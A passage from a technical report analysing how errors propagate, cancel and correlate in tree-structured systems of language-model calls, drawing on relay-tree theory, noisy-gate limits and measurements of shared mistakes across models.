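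That could be true for some mistakes. A subagent that sees a tool call fail can try again and leave the failure out of its report. But if a leaf call misreads a pressure of 8 bar as 80, the node above it receives only a plausible sentence about high pressure. Unless that node checks the original file or compares the finding with another report, it has no particular reason to drop this finding instead of a correct one. When nodes can't tell wrong findings from correct ones, they drop both at the same rate, and about 2% of what the root receives is wrong, whatever the tree's shape.

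Rong He has a different doubt about the formula, which is that it treats the whole task as failed if a single item is wrong. The flat tree's 10^(−88) chance of success shows how harsh this is, since a good analyst could probably write a useful answer from 10,000 reports even if 200 were wrong. The paper suggests a graded penalty but doesn't develop one. If the harm depends on the share of wrong items instead of their number, and each item has the same 2% chance of being wrong, depth brings no benefit, even on Rong He's own assumption about where mistakes come from.

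Token use gives a separate argument for depth. Rong He compares trees with the same token budget, using the formula in which wide agents use more tokens because of rereading. A budget that lets a flat agent handle 403 findings lets a two-level tree handle about 1,040. The extra findings almost exactly offset the second level's loss of nearly half of what the tree would otherwise deliver. With a larger budget, the two-level tree delivers more than the flat agent. This argument applies only when there is more material to read, such as more web pages on a research question. It doesn't help with a fixed set of 10,000 reports, where using fewer tokens per finding can't produce new findings.

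### A bound that needs every leaf to be right

Roy and colleagues also prove an accuracy bound for λ-RLM, based on complete success. Let A be the chance that a model call on a leaf gives the right result, and let a be the chance that merging preserves a right answer. For an input of n tokens, leaves of at most τ tokens, and L levels with branching factor b, the bound is

accuracy ≥ A^(b·n/τ)·a^L

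The exponent b·n/τ is the number of leaves, with the same rounding allowance as in the cost bound. The proof requires every leaf to be right, which is far stricter than many tasks need. With 10,000 leaves and A = 0.99, the first factor is about 10^(−44) even without the rounding allowance. Yet a search for one fact may need only the leaf that contains it, and a question about whether valve failures outnumber pump failures can be answered correctly despite hundreds of miscounted reports.

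The bound is too optimistic about merging if merges can fail separately. It includes one factor of a per level, which is right for a single finding on its way to the root. If the answer needs every merge to succeed, the bound should include one factor per node. For the narrow tree with a = 0.999, four factors give 99.6% and 1,111 factors give 33%. This may not matter much in λ-RLM, because code that adds up counts doesn't make random mistakes, but it would matter in a synthesis tree where every merge is a model call.

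Roy and colleagues' accuracy bound shrinks exponentially with the input length n, because its first factor has n in the exponent. The bound therefore doesn't support their conclusion that accuracy falls only as a power of n, whereas a single direct call gets exponentially worse. A power law follows from (A·a)^L, since L grows with the logarithm of n, but that expression counts one leaf-sized risk per level instead of one per leaf. λ-RLM's planner uses this milder expression to check whether a proposed tree will meet its accuracy target.

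The paper's result for decomposable tasks is closer to carrying many different findings. If each question depends on one leaf, and merging passes its answer up unchanged, the accuracy per question is A however long the input is. With A = 0.99, a tree of 10,000 leaves would deliver 9,900 correct findings on average, although the chance of getting all 10,000 right is practically zero.

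## The theory of combining many answers to one question

Suppose 81 model calls each read the file on the cracked weld and vote on whether the plant should shut down. Each call is right 60% of the time and errs independently of the others. One node could count all 81 votes, or nodes could take majorities of nine on two levels, or majorities of three on four levels. If the nodes count without mistakes, the results are:

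| Shape | b | L | Chance that the root is right | Fewest wrong votes that can win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 81 | 1 | 96.6% | 41 |
| Two levels of nine | 9 | 2 | 93.7% | 25 |
| Four levels of three | 3 | 4 | 89.9% | 16 |

In the tree of threes, each level turns an accuracy of p into 3p² − 2p³, so accuracy rises from 60% to 64.8%, 71.6%, 80.3% and 89.9%. All three trees are far more accurate than a single call, but the nested ones waste votes. A flat vote of about 40 calls is as accurate as the tree of threes, and a flat vote of fewer than 60 matches the two levels of nine.

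As in the earlier vote of nine calls, the waste comes from discarding the margin within each group. As the last column shows, 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 wrong leaves in the right places can make the final answer wrong in the tree of threes, and 5 × 5 = 25 can do so in the tree with two levels of nine.

### How fast errors shrink with more voters

Engineers have studied the same problem in sensor networks, where a *relay tree* passes readings from sensors at the bottom through nodes that only combine what they receive. Zhang, Chong and colleagues (2012), in *Error Probability Bounds for M-ary Relay Trees*, work out how the error at the root, P, depends on the number of leaves when every node sends a one-bit verdict. For odd b and majority voting, log(1/P) grows in proportion to

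N^(log_b((b+1)/2))

up to constant factors. The proof starts from a single node. If each of its inputs is wrong with a small probability a, the majority is wrong with a probability of at least a^((b+1)/2) and at most 2^(b−1) times that. Each level therefore multiplies log(1/error) by roughly (b+1)/2. After L levels the factor is ((b+1)/2)^L, which is the fewest-wrong-votes number from the table, and substituting L = log_b N gives the formula.

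The exponent is 0.63 at b = 3, 0.73 at b = 9 and 0.85 at b = 101, compared with 1 for a flat vote. These differences matter a great deal once the error is small. If nine trees are each wrong 1% of the time, a single majority vote over all nine is wrong about 12 times in a billion, while two levels of three-way votes are wrong about 270 times in a billion.

The exponent is less informative for weak voters. The upper bound on the error gives no information unless the inputs are wrong less than 2^−(b−1) of the time, which is 25% at b = 3 but only 0.4% at b = 9. If the leaves are wrong 40% of the time, the lower levels must first reduce the error to that range. In the 81-vote example, they never do at b = 9, so the exact figures in the table are a better guide than the theorem.

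Trees with an even branching factor do worse because their nodes have to break ties. If a node breaks ties by tossing a coin, a vote of four is exactly as accurate as a vote of three, and the exponent becomes log_b(b/2). The exponent is then 0.5 at b = 4, below the 0.63 at b = 3, and zero at b = 2. Two votes either agree or cancel out, so a binary majority tree with 16,384 leaves is no more accurate than one leaf.

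A binary tree can reduce error under a different rule, which Zhang, Pezeshki and colleagues (2011) analyse in *Error Probability Bounds for Balanced Binary Relay Trees*. Each node favours whichever answer is less likely to be a mistake. In practice the levels soon alternate between reporting "shut down" if either child does and reporting it only if both do. If the leaves raise false alarms and miss real dangers at a rate of 10% each, the first level raises false alarms to 19% and cuts misses to 1%. After the second level, the rates are 3.6% and 2.0%. Their average is 2.8%, the same error as a flat vote of the four leaves. Over many levels, log(1/P) grows as the square root of N.

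### What a one-bit verdict throws away

Other voting rules can't do much better than this. *Subexponential convergence for information aggregation on regular trees* (Kanoria and Montanari, 2011) proves that with one-bit messages, no set of rules beats the exponent log_b((b+1)/2), even if each node has its own rule. Majority voting reaches that limit for odd b.

Richer messages help more. Kanoria and Montanari also consider messages with m possible values and the same rule at every node. Under a mild technical condition, the best exponent lies between 1 − C₁/m and 1 − exp(−C₂·m), for some constants C₁ and C₂, so it approaches 1 as m grows. In the example, a node that reports "five of nine for shutdown" instead of "shut down" loses no information about the vote count, so the root can add up the tallies and get the same 96.6% as a flat vote. A tally takes a language model perhaps ten tokens.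 If the votes come in a fixed format, ordinary code can add them, and most of the theory of nested majorities no longer applies. It remains relevant where a node has to read arguments and reach its own verdict.

One-bit messages limit accuracy even more in a chain, the running-summary arrangement described earlier. Kanoria and Montanari recount a result of Hellman and Cover about chains in which each step combines one new piece of evidence with the verdict so far and passes on a yes or no. If every step follows the same rule and no single piece of evidence is overwhelming, the error never falls below some positive level, however long the chain. With three or more possible messages and a different rule for each step, the error can go to zero, but more slowly than exponentially.

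### When a tree can keep pace with a flat vote

The exponents above apply when b is fixed and the tree grows taller. If the number of levels is fixed and the nodes grow wider, the loss is much smaller. With plain majorities on L levels, a wrong answer needs at least about N/2^L votes to win, which is half the leaves for a flat vote and a quarter for two levels. For a fixed L, this minimum grows in proportion to N.

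Tay, Tsitsiklis and Win (2008), in *Data Fusion Trees for Detection*, prove a stronger result, that a tree of bounded height can match a flat one. False alarms must stay below a fixed limit, say 5% of safe plants, and the tree is designed to make missed dangers as rare as possible within that limit. The chance of a miss then falls exponentially with the number of nodes, at the same rate as in a flat tree, if the share of nodes that are leaves approaches 100% as the tree grows.

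A tree with two nodes below the root shows how this is possible. Each node reads half the leaves, and the root declares the plant safe only if both nodes do. If each node's false-alarm rate is below half the limit, the root's rate stays within the limit. A danger goes unnoticed only if both nodes miss it. If each node misses it with probability e^(−c·N/2), both miss it with probability e^(−c·N), which is the flat rate.

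With many nodes below the root, this simple rule lets false alarms accumulate, so the nodes need carefully chosen thresholds that may be far from a majority. The condition on the leaves also matters, because a tree in which every first-level node reads only two leaves is strictly worse than a flat one. Tay and colleagues show that for trees in which only the leaves see evidence, the condition is necessary as well as sufficient, as long as summarising always loses some information. Leaves make up 99% of the wide tree for the 10,000 incident reports and 90% of the narrow one. If b stays at 10, adding more reports never raises that share above 90%.

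The match also disappears if both kinds of mistake count towards one overall error rate. A tree with more than one level is then generally worse than a flat one, even when almost every node is a leaf. Tay, Tsitsiklis and Win prove in *Bayesian Detection in Bounded Height Tree Networks* that the error still falls exponentially, but it does so at a lower rate. Even under the criterion where the rates match, they match only in the limit of very large trees, so a two-level tree with a few hundred leaves can do worse than a flat vote.

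All these results assume that every message arrives. Zhang, Chong and colleagues (2012), in *Detection Performance in Balanced Binary Relay Trees with Node and Link Failures*, study the binary tree with alternating rules when messages can be lost. The tree keeps its square-root rate if and only if the chance of a loss falls fast enough towards the root, squaring about every two levels, for example from 10% to 1% to 0.01%. For a tree of model calls, this suggests using retries on the upper levels, where there are few calls and each carries the votes of many leaves.

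### Verdicts that flip between levels

A reversed verdict counts for the wrong side instead of just going uncounted, as a lost one does. For example, a first-level node might write "shut down unless the pressure can be held below 8 bar", and the node above might read that as a vote to keep running. Let ε now stand for the flip rate, the chance that a verdict is reversed between one node and the next.

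It is easier to work with the *bias* u = 2p − 1, which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for perfect accuracy. An accuracy of 60% is a bias of 0.2. A flip rate of ε multiplies the bias by θ = 1 − 2ε, so flips at 15% shrink 0.2 to 0.14. The majority vote then raises the bias again. For b = 3, substituting p = (1 + u)/2 into 3p² − 2p³ gives an output bias of

f(u) = (3u − u³)/2

When u is small, the cubic term hardly matters and the vote multiplies the bias by 1.5. For any odd b, this multiplier is the slope of the majority map at chance:

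slope = b · C(b−1, (b−1)/2) / 2^(b−1)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The formula holds because one voter decides the result only if the other b − 1 are evenly split. When everyone is close to guessing, the chance of an even split is C(b−1, (b−1)/2)/2^(b−1), and any of the b voters might be the decisive one.

One full level, a flip and then a vote, multiplies a weak bias by θ times the slope. If that product is above 1, weak signals grow from level to level. If it is 1 or less, they shrink. The highest tolerable flip rate is therefore (1 − 1/slope)/2:

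| b | Slope at chance | Deep trees amplify if the flip rate is below |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.50 | 16.7% |
| 5 | 1.88 | 23.3% |
| 9 | 2.46 | 29.7% |
| 101 | 8.04 | 43.8% |

Liu and colleagues prove that this boundary also holds for strong signals. The majority map flattens as u grows, so the multiplier is highest at chance. A tree that shrinks weak signals therefore shrinks all signals, and as it gets deeper, its verdict approaches a coin toss even if every leaf is right. Shared mistakes make the boundary stricter because identical errors don't cancel out.

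Above the boundary, accuracy settles at a ceiling that doesn't depend on the leaves. For b = 3 the ceiling is where one more level leaves the bias unchanged, and solving f(θu) = u gives

u² = (3θ − 2)/θ³

At a flip rate of 5%, θ is 0.9 and u is 0.98, so the ceiling is an accuracy of 99%. At 15%, the ceiling is 77%. At 20%, 3θ − 2 is negative, so no positive solution exists and the accuracy falls to 50%. These figures are for the root's verdict before anyone passes it on. Hajek and Weller (1991), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, allow a flip after every vote, including the last, which lowers the first two ceilings to 94% and 69%.

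The boundary and the ceiling both describe very deep trees. For the 81 votes, flips do most of their damage well before either applies. The next table gives the chance that the root is right, with leaves that are right 60% of the time as before:

| Flip rate | Flat | Two levels of nine | Four levels of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 94% | 90% |
| 5% | 95% | 89% | 79% |
| 15% | 90% | 77% | 62% |
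| 20% | 86% | 71% | 56% |

A flip rate of 15% is within the limit for b = 3, so the tree of threes amplifies the signal, but only from 60% to 62%. Each level raises a weak bias by 5%. To reach 75%, the tree would need more than thirty levels, and so more than 10^14 leaves. The theorem separates trees that eventually help from trees that eventually fail, but a tree just within the limit is of no practical use.

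Flips affect the flat vote much less because each leaf's verdict has only one chance to flip, and the flips largely cancel in the count. Designers can also measure the flip rate. Liu and colleagues suggest encoding known labels in messages of the intended length and recording how often the receiving model decodes them wrongly. A plain "yes" in a fixed field should rarely flip. A verdict is more likely to flip if it sits within three paragraphs of qualifications or if the next node is free to reconsider it.

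### From von Neumann's gates to broadcasting on trees

The flip problem is older than language models. In a 1956 paper, John von Neumann asked how to build a reliable computer from gates that each give the wrong output with some fixed probability. His method, as Evans and Schulman (2003) summarise it in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, was to run three copies of each computation and insert levels of three-input majority gates to correct errors. This works if the gates fail less than 0.73% of the time. Von Neumann also saw that it can't work at a failure rate of 1/6 or more, because a majority gate is then less reliable than its inputs.

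It took 35 years to show that 1/6 is the true limit for three-input gates in a tree. Hajek and Weller proved that at or above this rate no other kind of three-input gate does any better than majority voting at preserving a single bit through many levels. Below it, a tree of such gates can compute anything with an error rate bounded below one half. Evans and Schulman extended the result to every odd number of inputs, with a limit of

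1/2 − 2^(b−2)/(b · C(b−1, (b−1)/2))

which is the formula behind the table of flip rates. For gates with two inputs, Falk Unger found that the exact limit for trees is about 8.9%. This is another case where two inputs can achieve something if the nodes don't rely on majority voting.

These limits imply that if each verdict in a review tree flips 20% of the time and each node reads three verdicts, no one-bit rule can make a deep tree reliable. The remaining options are fewer flips, wider nodes or messages that carry more than a verdict. For wider nodes, *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) derives a gate width that is sufficient for a desired level of reliability.

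Error correction also takes a lot of computation. Hajek and Weller's construction replaces the input to a gate with a voting tree over 3^L independent copies of everything below it. A system of agents that copied this design would have to rerun whole subtrees from the start, since three readings of one subtree's report would share that report's mistakes.

A related problem runs in the opposite direction. In *broadcasting on trees*, the root holds one bit and sends it to its b children. Every child passes the bit on to b children of its own, and each transmission flips it with probability ε. The question is whether someone who sees all the leaves of a very deep tree can still guess the root's bit better than by tossing a coin. Evans, Kenyon, Peres and Schulman studied this in *Broadcasting on Trees and the Ising Model* (2000). According to Liu and colleagues, the answer is yes exactly when

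b·θ² > 1

A rough calculation shows why θ is squared. Each leaf is biased toward the root's value by θ^L. Adding up the b^L leaves gives a signal of (b·θ)^L, while the random variation in the sum is at least about b^(L/2), the square root of the number of leaves. The signal-to-noise ratio is at best (√b·θ)^L, which grows with depth only if b·θ² is above 1.

This condition allows a higher flip rate than majority voting does: up to 21.1% at b = 3, 27.6% at b = 5 and 33.3% at b = 9. At b = 3 and a flip rate of 20%, b·θ² is 1.08, so the leaves of a deep broadcast tree still hold some information about the root. In a tree of majority votes with the same b and flip rate, a weak bias is multiplied by 0.9 at each level and shrinks toward zero. For wide nodes, the slope of the majority vote at chance is about 0.8·√b, so majority voting needs a θ about 25% higher than the broadcasting condition does.

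The gap arises because one ideal reader in broadcasting sees every leaf and can weigh the whole pattern, while each node in a review tree receives b verdicts, discards the margin and sends on a single bit that may flip again. The broadcasting condition is therefore too lenient for a tree of one-bit verdicts, but it is an outer limit for noisy gates. *Strong Data-Processing Inequalities and their Applications to Reliable Computation* (2024) proves that reliable computation is impossible at failure rates of 1/2 − 1/(2√b) or more, which is the same boundary. The proof also covers networks in which one gate's output feeds several others.

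### Averaging numerical estimates

Some questions call for a number, such as how many tonnes of solvent leaked. Nodes can then average their inputs instead of voting. Let v be the average squared error of each estimate, and suppose that every time a node reads an estimate it adds an independent error with variance σ², perhaps from rounding or from a vague summary. Averaging b independent inputs divides the total by b, so one level gives

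new v = (v + σ²)/b

Repeating this step many times removes the leaves' own errors but not the errors added on the way. Setting the new v equal to the old one gives the floor that Liu and colleagues derive,

v = σ²/(b − 1)

and correlated errors raise it further. Suppose that 10,000 calls each make an estimate with a typical error of 20 tonnes, and each reading adds a typical error of 5 tonnes. The variances are then 400 and 25. The final answer has a typical error of 0.2 tonnes in the flat tree, 0.5 in the wide tree and 1.7 in the narrow tree. With b = 3 it is 3.5 tonnes. The leaves' errors contribute only 0.2 tonnes in the first three trees, and almost everything above that comes from reading and rewriting.

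If the leaves are already good, averaging in a narrow tree can increase the error. Leaves with a typical error of 1 tonne would produce a final error of 1.7 tonnes at b = 10, so the company would do better to pick one leaf at random. But averaging doesn't collapse the way a majority tree can. However large σ² is, the error stops at the floor and doesn't keep growing with depth. Asking nodes for a probability of danger instead of a verdict may therefore be safer in a deep tree, if the model reports such probabilities consistently.

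### One stronger agent or many weaker ones

So far the comparisons have held the number of leaves fixed. Liu and colleagues also ask whether a tree of voters is a better use of a budget than one agent that thinks for longer. They assume that a single agent's bias grows as x^β, where x is its budget and β measures how much it gains from extra computation. (This β is unrelated to Rong He's exponent for yield.)

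In a tree, each level multiplies a weak bias by G, which is θ times the slope at chance. After L levels the factor is G^L, and since N = b^L, this equals N raised to the power

log G / log b

Liu and colleagues call this the *organization exponent*. Doubling the budget roughly doubles the number of leaves. So while the bias is still small, a large enough tree outperforms the single agent if and only if the organization exponent is greater than β.

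Without flips, the exponent is 0.37 at b = 3 and 0.41 at b = 9. A 5% flip rate lowers these to 0.27 and 0.36. The exponent cannot exceed 0.5, because the slope at chance is at most √b. If a single agent's bias grows at least as fast as the square root of its budget, no majority tree will overtake it in this range. When a tree does overtake the single agent, its leaves should get more than the minimum budget. At b = 9, without flips and with β = 0.2, the best plan gives each leaf's thinking about as much budget as passing its messages up the tree.

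The comparison is useful mainly for hard questions on which agents do little better than chance. On easier questions, the tree may be near its maximum accuracy before the exponents make any difference. Liu and colleagues tested the theory only with simulated voters that obeyed its assumptions, so separate experiments are needed to find the value of β for a real model on a real task and whether it stays constant.

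### When narrower nodes win

In every comparison so far, the wider tree has won. The reason is that all nodes had the same flip rate, whatever their width. A narrow tree needs nodes that make fewer mistakes because they have less to read, and the organization exponent gives the size of the advantage they need. For weak signals, the better of two trees with the same leaves is the one with the higher value of

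log(θ(b) × slope(b)) / log b

where θ(b) now depends on the branching factor. Consider replacing each node that reads nine verdicts with two levels of nodes that read three. Two narrow levels multiply a weak bias by (1.5·θ(3))², and the wide node multiplies it by 2.46·θ(9). The narrow design wins if

θ(9) < 0.914·θ(3)²

If three-way nodes never flip a verdict, nine-way nodes do worse only when they flip more than 4.3% of theirs. If three-way nodes flip 2%, the threshold rises to 7.9%. The 81 votes follow this pattern even though their signal isn't especially weak. The tree of threes with 2% flips is right 85.8% of the time, compared with 83.2% for two levels of nine with 10% flips and 89.0% with 5% flips.

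Errors of this kind hurt the flat tree less. Even if its one node misread one vote in five, it would still be right 86% of the time, slightly more often than the tree of threes with a 2% flip rate. Independent misreadings mostly cancel out over 81 votes.

A node's mistakes in its own final verdict don't cancel out. A model that reads 81 arguments may lose track and reach the wrong conclusion, and no later vote can correct that mistake at the root. If every three-way node counts its inputs correctly but reports the wrong verdict 2% of the time, the tree of threes is right 85.3% of the time. A flat node does worse than this if it reports the wrong verdict more than about 12% of the time. Narrow nodes would therefore do better on these 81 votes only if the rate of wrong verdicts rose at least sixfold between three inputs and 81.

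## Measurements of how often models make the same mistake

Voting and averaging remove only the mistakes that voters don't share, so the gains in a real tree depend on how often two model calls go wrong together. Let e₁ and e₂ be the error rates of two calls that answer the same yes-or-no questions, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard identity for the chance that both are wrong:

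both wrong = e₁·e₂ + ρ·√(e₁(1 − e₁)·e₂(1 − e₂))

If two calls are each wrong on 10% of questions and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of questions. If the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.4, both are wrong on 4.6%, and if ρ is 1, both are wrong on 10%.

Drawing each answer separately at random doesn't make errors independent in this sense. If a model misreads certain questions nearly every time, two calls to it will fail on the same questions, no matter how randomly each call picks its words.

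### Surveys of many models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 models on 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on the Hugging Face questions (13% expected by chance) and 60% of the time on the Helm questions (33% expected by chance). The paper also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the deviations from human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65.

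Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often, but only by 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face questions and 2 on Helm. Accuracy was a stronger predictor on Helm, where an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with about 5 points more agreement on wrong answers. Accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

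Agreement on wrong answers differs from ρ. It doesn't measure how often both models are wrong, and one tempting wrong option can raise it even if the models fail on unrelated questions. For yes-or-no verdicts it is always 100%, because there is only one possible wrong answer.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for accuracy with a measure called CAPA:

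similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree, so a score of 0 means no more overlap than chance. The measure also uses the probabilities models give to each option. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five accuracy bands and compared each model with models from other developers in the same band. On both benchmarks, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of this trend.

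The same paper asked nine models to judge free-text answers. Each judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after adjusting for the models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen judge accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice test (51% against 41%).

For a tree of voters, the most useful comparison is between copies of one model and a mixture of models. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found an error correlation of 0.80 between repeated samples from one model and 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. Chen also tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 competition mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them (5.2%). Voting cannot solve those 17 problems because no leaf has the right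 answer, although a node could still solve one by doing new work.

Statistical models fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 would fail on only about 2% of problems. The error reflects more than a poor fit, because Chen proves that with three or more models, two groups can have identical error rates and pairwise correlations but fail together at different rates. On 79 graduate-level science questions, at least one model was right every time when the questions were multiple choice, but every model failed on ten of them when they required free-form answers. With dozens of models and four options, at least one model usually guesses right, so multiple-choice surveys may understate joint failure in written reports.

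*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors in numerical estimates by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some of this correlation would remain even if the models made no mistakes, because perfect forecasters would all look wrong when an unlikely event happened. But this also applies to human forecasters, so it can't easily explain the gap.

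### How many independent votes a panel holds

A formula from survey statistics converts correlation into a number of votes. If N voters have an average pairwise correlation of ρ, their average is as reliable as that of

N_eff = N/(1 + (N − 1)·ρ)

independent voters. As N grows, this approaches 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.4, no number of voters is worth more than 2.5 independent ones.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority label of 100 human annotators counted as the right answer. The average correlation over 1,000 items was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent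 errors. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

Some of these items are ambiguous, and the annotators' majority may not always be right. But on items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes. Kohli estimates that panels of ten human annotators are worth between 4.0 and 5.8.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, ask how the count grows as a team gets larger. They borrow the name from Maximilien Ringelmann, whose rope-pulling data, published in 1913, showed output per person falling as groups grew. Their law lets the correlation fall with team size as c·N^(−β), which gives

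N_eff = N/(1 + c·(N − 1)·N^(−β))

This β is unrelated to the earlier exponents of the same name. If β is 0, the team's effective number of independent agents cannot exceed 1/c. If β is between 0 and 1, the effective number keeps growing, but only as N^β.

The main experiments used three open models with seven to eight billion parameters, in teams of up to 30. The agents answered hard multiple-choice questions, arithmetic word problems and graduate-level science questions, then revised their answers over two rounds. When agents of the main model, Qwen2.5-7B, could read each other's answers, the fitted ceilings were 1.2, 1.8 and 1.2 effective agents on the three tasks. These figures measure the variety of final answers, which can be misleading. On the arithmetic problems, 30 agents that only reread their own work produced as much variety as six independent answers. When the researchers measured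 whether agents were right or wrong together, the same team's ceiling was about 1.4, because much of the variety came from different wrong numbers.

The agents made many of the same errors before they exchanged anything. First-round correctness correlated at 0.96 on the multiple-choice questions and 0.92 on the science questions, so 30 calls were equivalent to only 1.04 and 1.08 independent votes, respectively. This contradicts the paper's remark that independent sampling has zero correlation by construction, which is true for repeated draws on a single question but not across a set of questions. The correlations are also higher than Chen's 0.80, perhaps because the models were small and the sampling setting allowed little randomness.

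For Qwen2.5-7B, a law fitted to teams of two to five predicted the effective size of larger teams with an average error of 5.5%. A simpler formula that assumes constant correlation had an error of 8.3%, so the law's extra exponent improves the prediction only modestly. For a tree of voters, a small pilot and the constant-correlation formula may be enough.

### Whether different models or prompts help

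Using several models instead of copies of one helps when the models are similarly accurate. With three answers per question, Chen found that a mixed group of such models beat repeated samples from the best model by an average of 2.7 percentage points. When models were not matched for accuracy, majority votes of three different models did worse than the best of the three, by 2 points on an easier set of questions and 10 on a harder one. The weaker models outvoted the strong one more often than they corrected it.

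Choosing models from different companies makes their mistakes only slightly less correlated. In Kohli's panel, pairs from the same family had correlations of about 0.44, and pairs from different families averaged 0.39. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. A panel with the best judge from each of the seven families was worth 1.93 independent votes, less than the full panel of nine judges was worth.

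Gorbett and colleagues found a clearer fall in correlation but hardly any practical gain. They tested 15 open models with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations instead of its written answer. Pairing probes from different model families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This can happen because, in the identity at the start of this section, the error rates contribute to joint failure separately from ρ, so a less similar but less accurate partner may be no improvement.

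In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments on multiple-choice questions, combining three model families raised the fitted ceiling from 1.2 to 1.9 effective agents, but the measured variety at 30 agents rose only from 1.12 to 1.34.

Company names may be a poor guide to how models differ. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by how well a compression program could use one model's text to shorten another's. They adjusted the score for text length and character frequency so that it mainly reflected the text's structure. Pairs with less structure in common shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, while differences in meaning predicted no reduction once structure was held constant. Groups of five models chosen by this score gave about 10% fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable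 groups, a useful gain but far smaller than independent errors would bring.

Changing the prompt has had less effect. Kohli reworded the instructions, reversed the order of the labels and raised the sampling temperature, and the correlation stayed between 0.39 and 0.40. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised it to 0.46. A larger change to the task may reduce shared mistakes more. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), models translated programming tasks into formal specifications. Two wrong specifications had the same meaning 25.2% of the time when they were written in the same formal language and 21.9% of the time when they were written in different ones. On a second benchmark, the rate fell from 10.1% to 5.7%.

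### How correlation lowers the tolerable flip rate

Liu and colleagues' common-vote model also shows how shared mistakes change the majority map. A common vote, which occurs with probability ρ, passes through the majority unchanged, so if f(u) is the output bias for independent votes with bias u, the correlated version is

f_ρ(u) = ρ·u + (1 − ρ)·f(u)

The slope at chance becomes ρ + (1 − ρ) times its independent value. With b = 3 and ρ = 0.5, it drops from 1.5 to 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25. The highest tolerable flip rate, (1 − 1/slope)/2, therefore falls from 16.7% to 10%. The same calculation gives these limits for other trees:

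| b | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.7% | 11.5% | 10.0% | 4.5% |
| 9 | 29.7% | 23.4% | 21.1% | 11.3% |
| 101 | 43.8% | 40.4% | 38.9% | 29.2% |

In Chen's measurements, a mixture of models is close to the 0.4 column and copies of one model match the 0.8 column. Narrow trees of copies can therefore tolerate very few misread verdicts. Even these limits are too high if ρ changes from one level to the next.

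### Why a constant correlation flatters deep trees

Liu and colleagues define ρ as the correlation between siblings. They acknowledge that ρ may depend on depth but hold it constant to keep the mathematics tractable. The test of that assumption below is original to this report.

Suppose all leaves estimate the same quantity, each with mean squared error v₀, and every pair of leaves has correlation ρ. A node that averages n leaves, directly or through lower nodes, has a squared error of

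v₀·(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Two sibling nodes have no leaves in common. Still, each leaf under one has a covariance of ρ·v₀ with each leaf under the other, so the two averages also have a covariance of ρ·v₀. Dividing this by the nodes' squared error gives

sibling correlation = ρ/(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With b = 3 and ρ = 0.5, the correlation between errors is 0.5 for leaves, 0.75 for first-level nodes and 0.9 for second-level nodes. Averaging reduces the errors that leaves make independently but not the ones they share, so errors become more correlated at each level up.

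At the root, n equals N, so the error in every uniform tree is v₀·(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N) and never falls below ρ·v₀. Liu and colleagues derive the same lower bound for the flat tree. In a deeper tree with constant ρ, however, their formula multiplies the leaves' error by ρ + (1 − ρ)/b at every level, so the predicted error shrinks towards zero as levels are added.

The solvent estimate from the previous section shows how much this matters. Each of 10,000 calls has a typical error of 20 tonnes, and each reading adds an independent error of 5 tonnes. The table gives the typical error of the final answer in tonnes:

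| Shape | Independent leaves | ρ = 0.5 between siblings at every level | ρ = 0.5 between all leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.2 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| b = 100 | 0.5 | 10.1 | 14.2 |
| b = 10 | 1.7 | 6.5 | 14.2 |
| b = 3 | 3.5 | 5.9 | 14.6 |

If the correlation between siblings is constant, the narrowest tree looks best and the flat tree worst. If all leaves are equally correlated, the tree's shape hardly matters because the error they share is much larger than the error that reading and rewriting add, though the flat tree is slightly better than the others.

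Each row describes a different set of leaves, so the middle column doesn't break the rule that a perfect reader of all the leaves can't do worse than a tree, even though it seems to. For sibling correlation to stay at 0.5 in a tree with b = 3, the correlation between leaves must fall by a third with each level, from 0.50 within a group to 0.33 between neighbouring groups, then 0.22 and 0.15. A flat average of those same leaves would have no more error than the tree.

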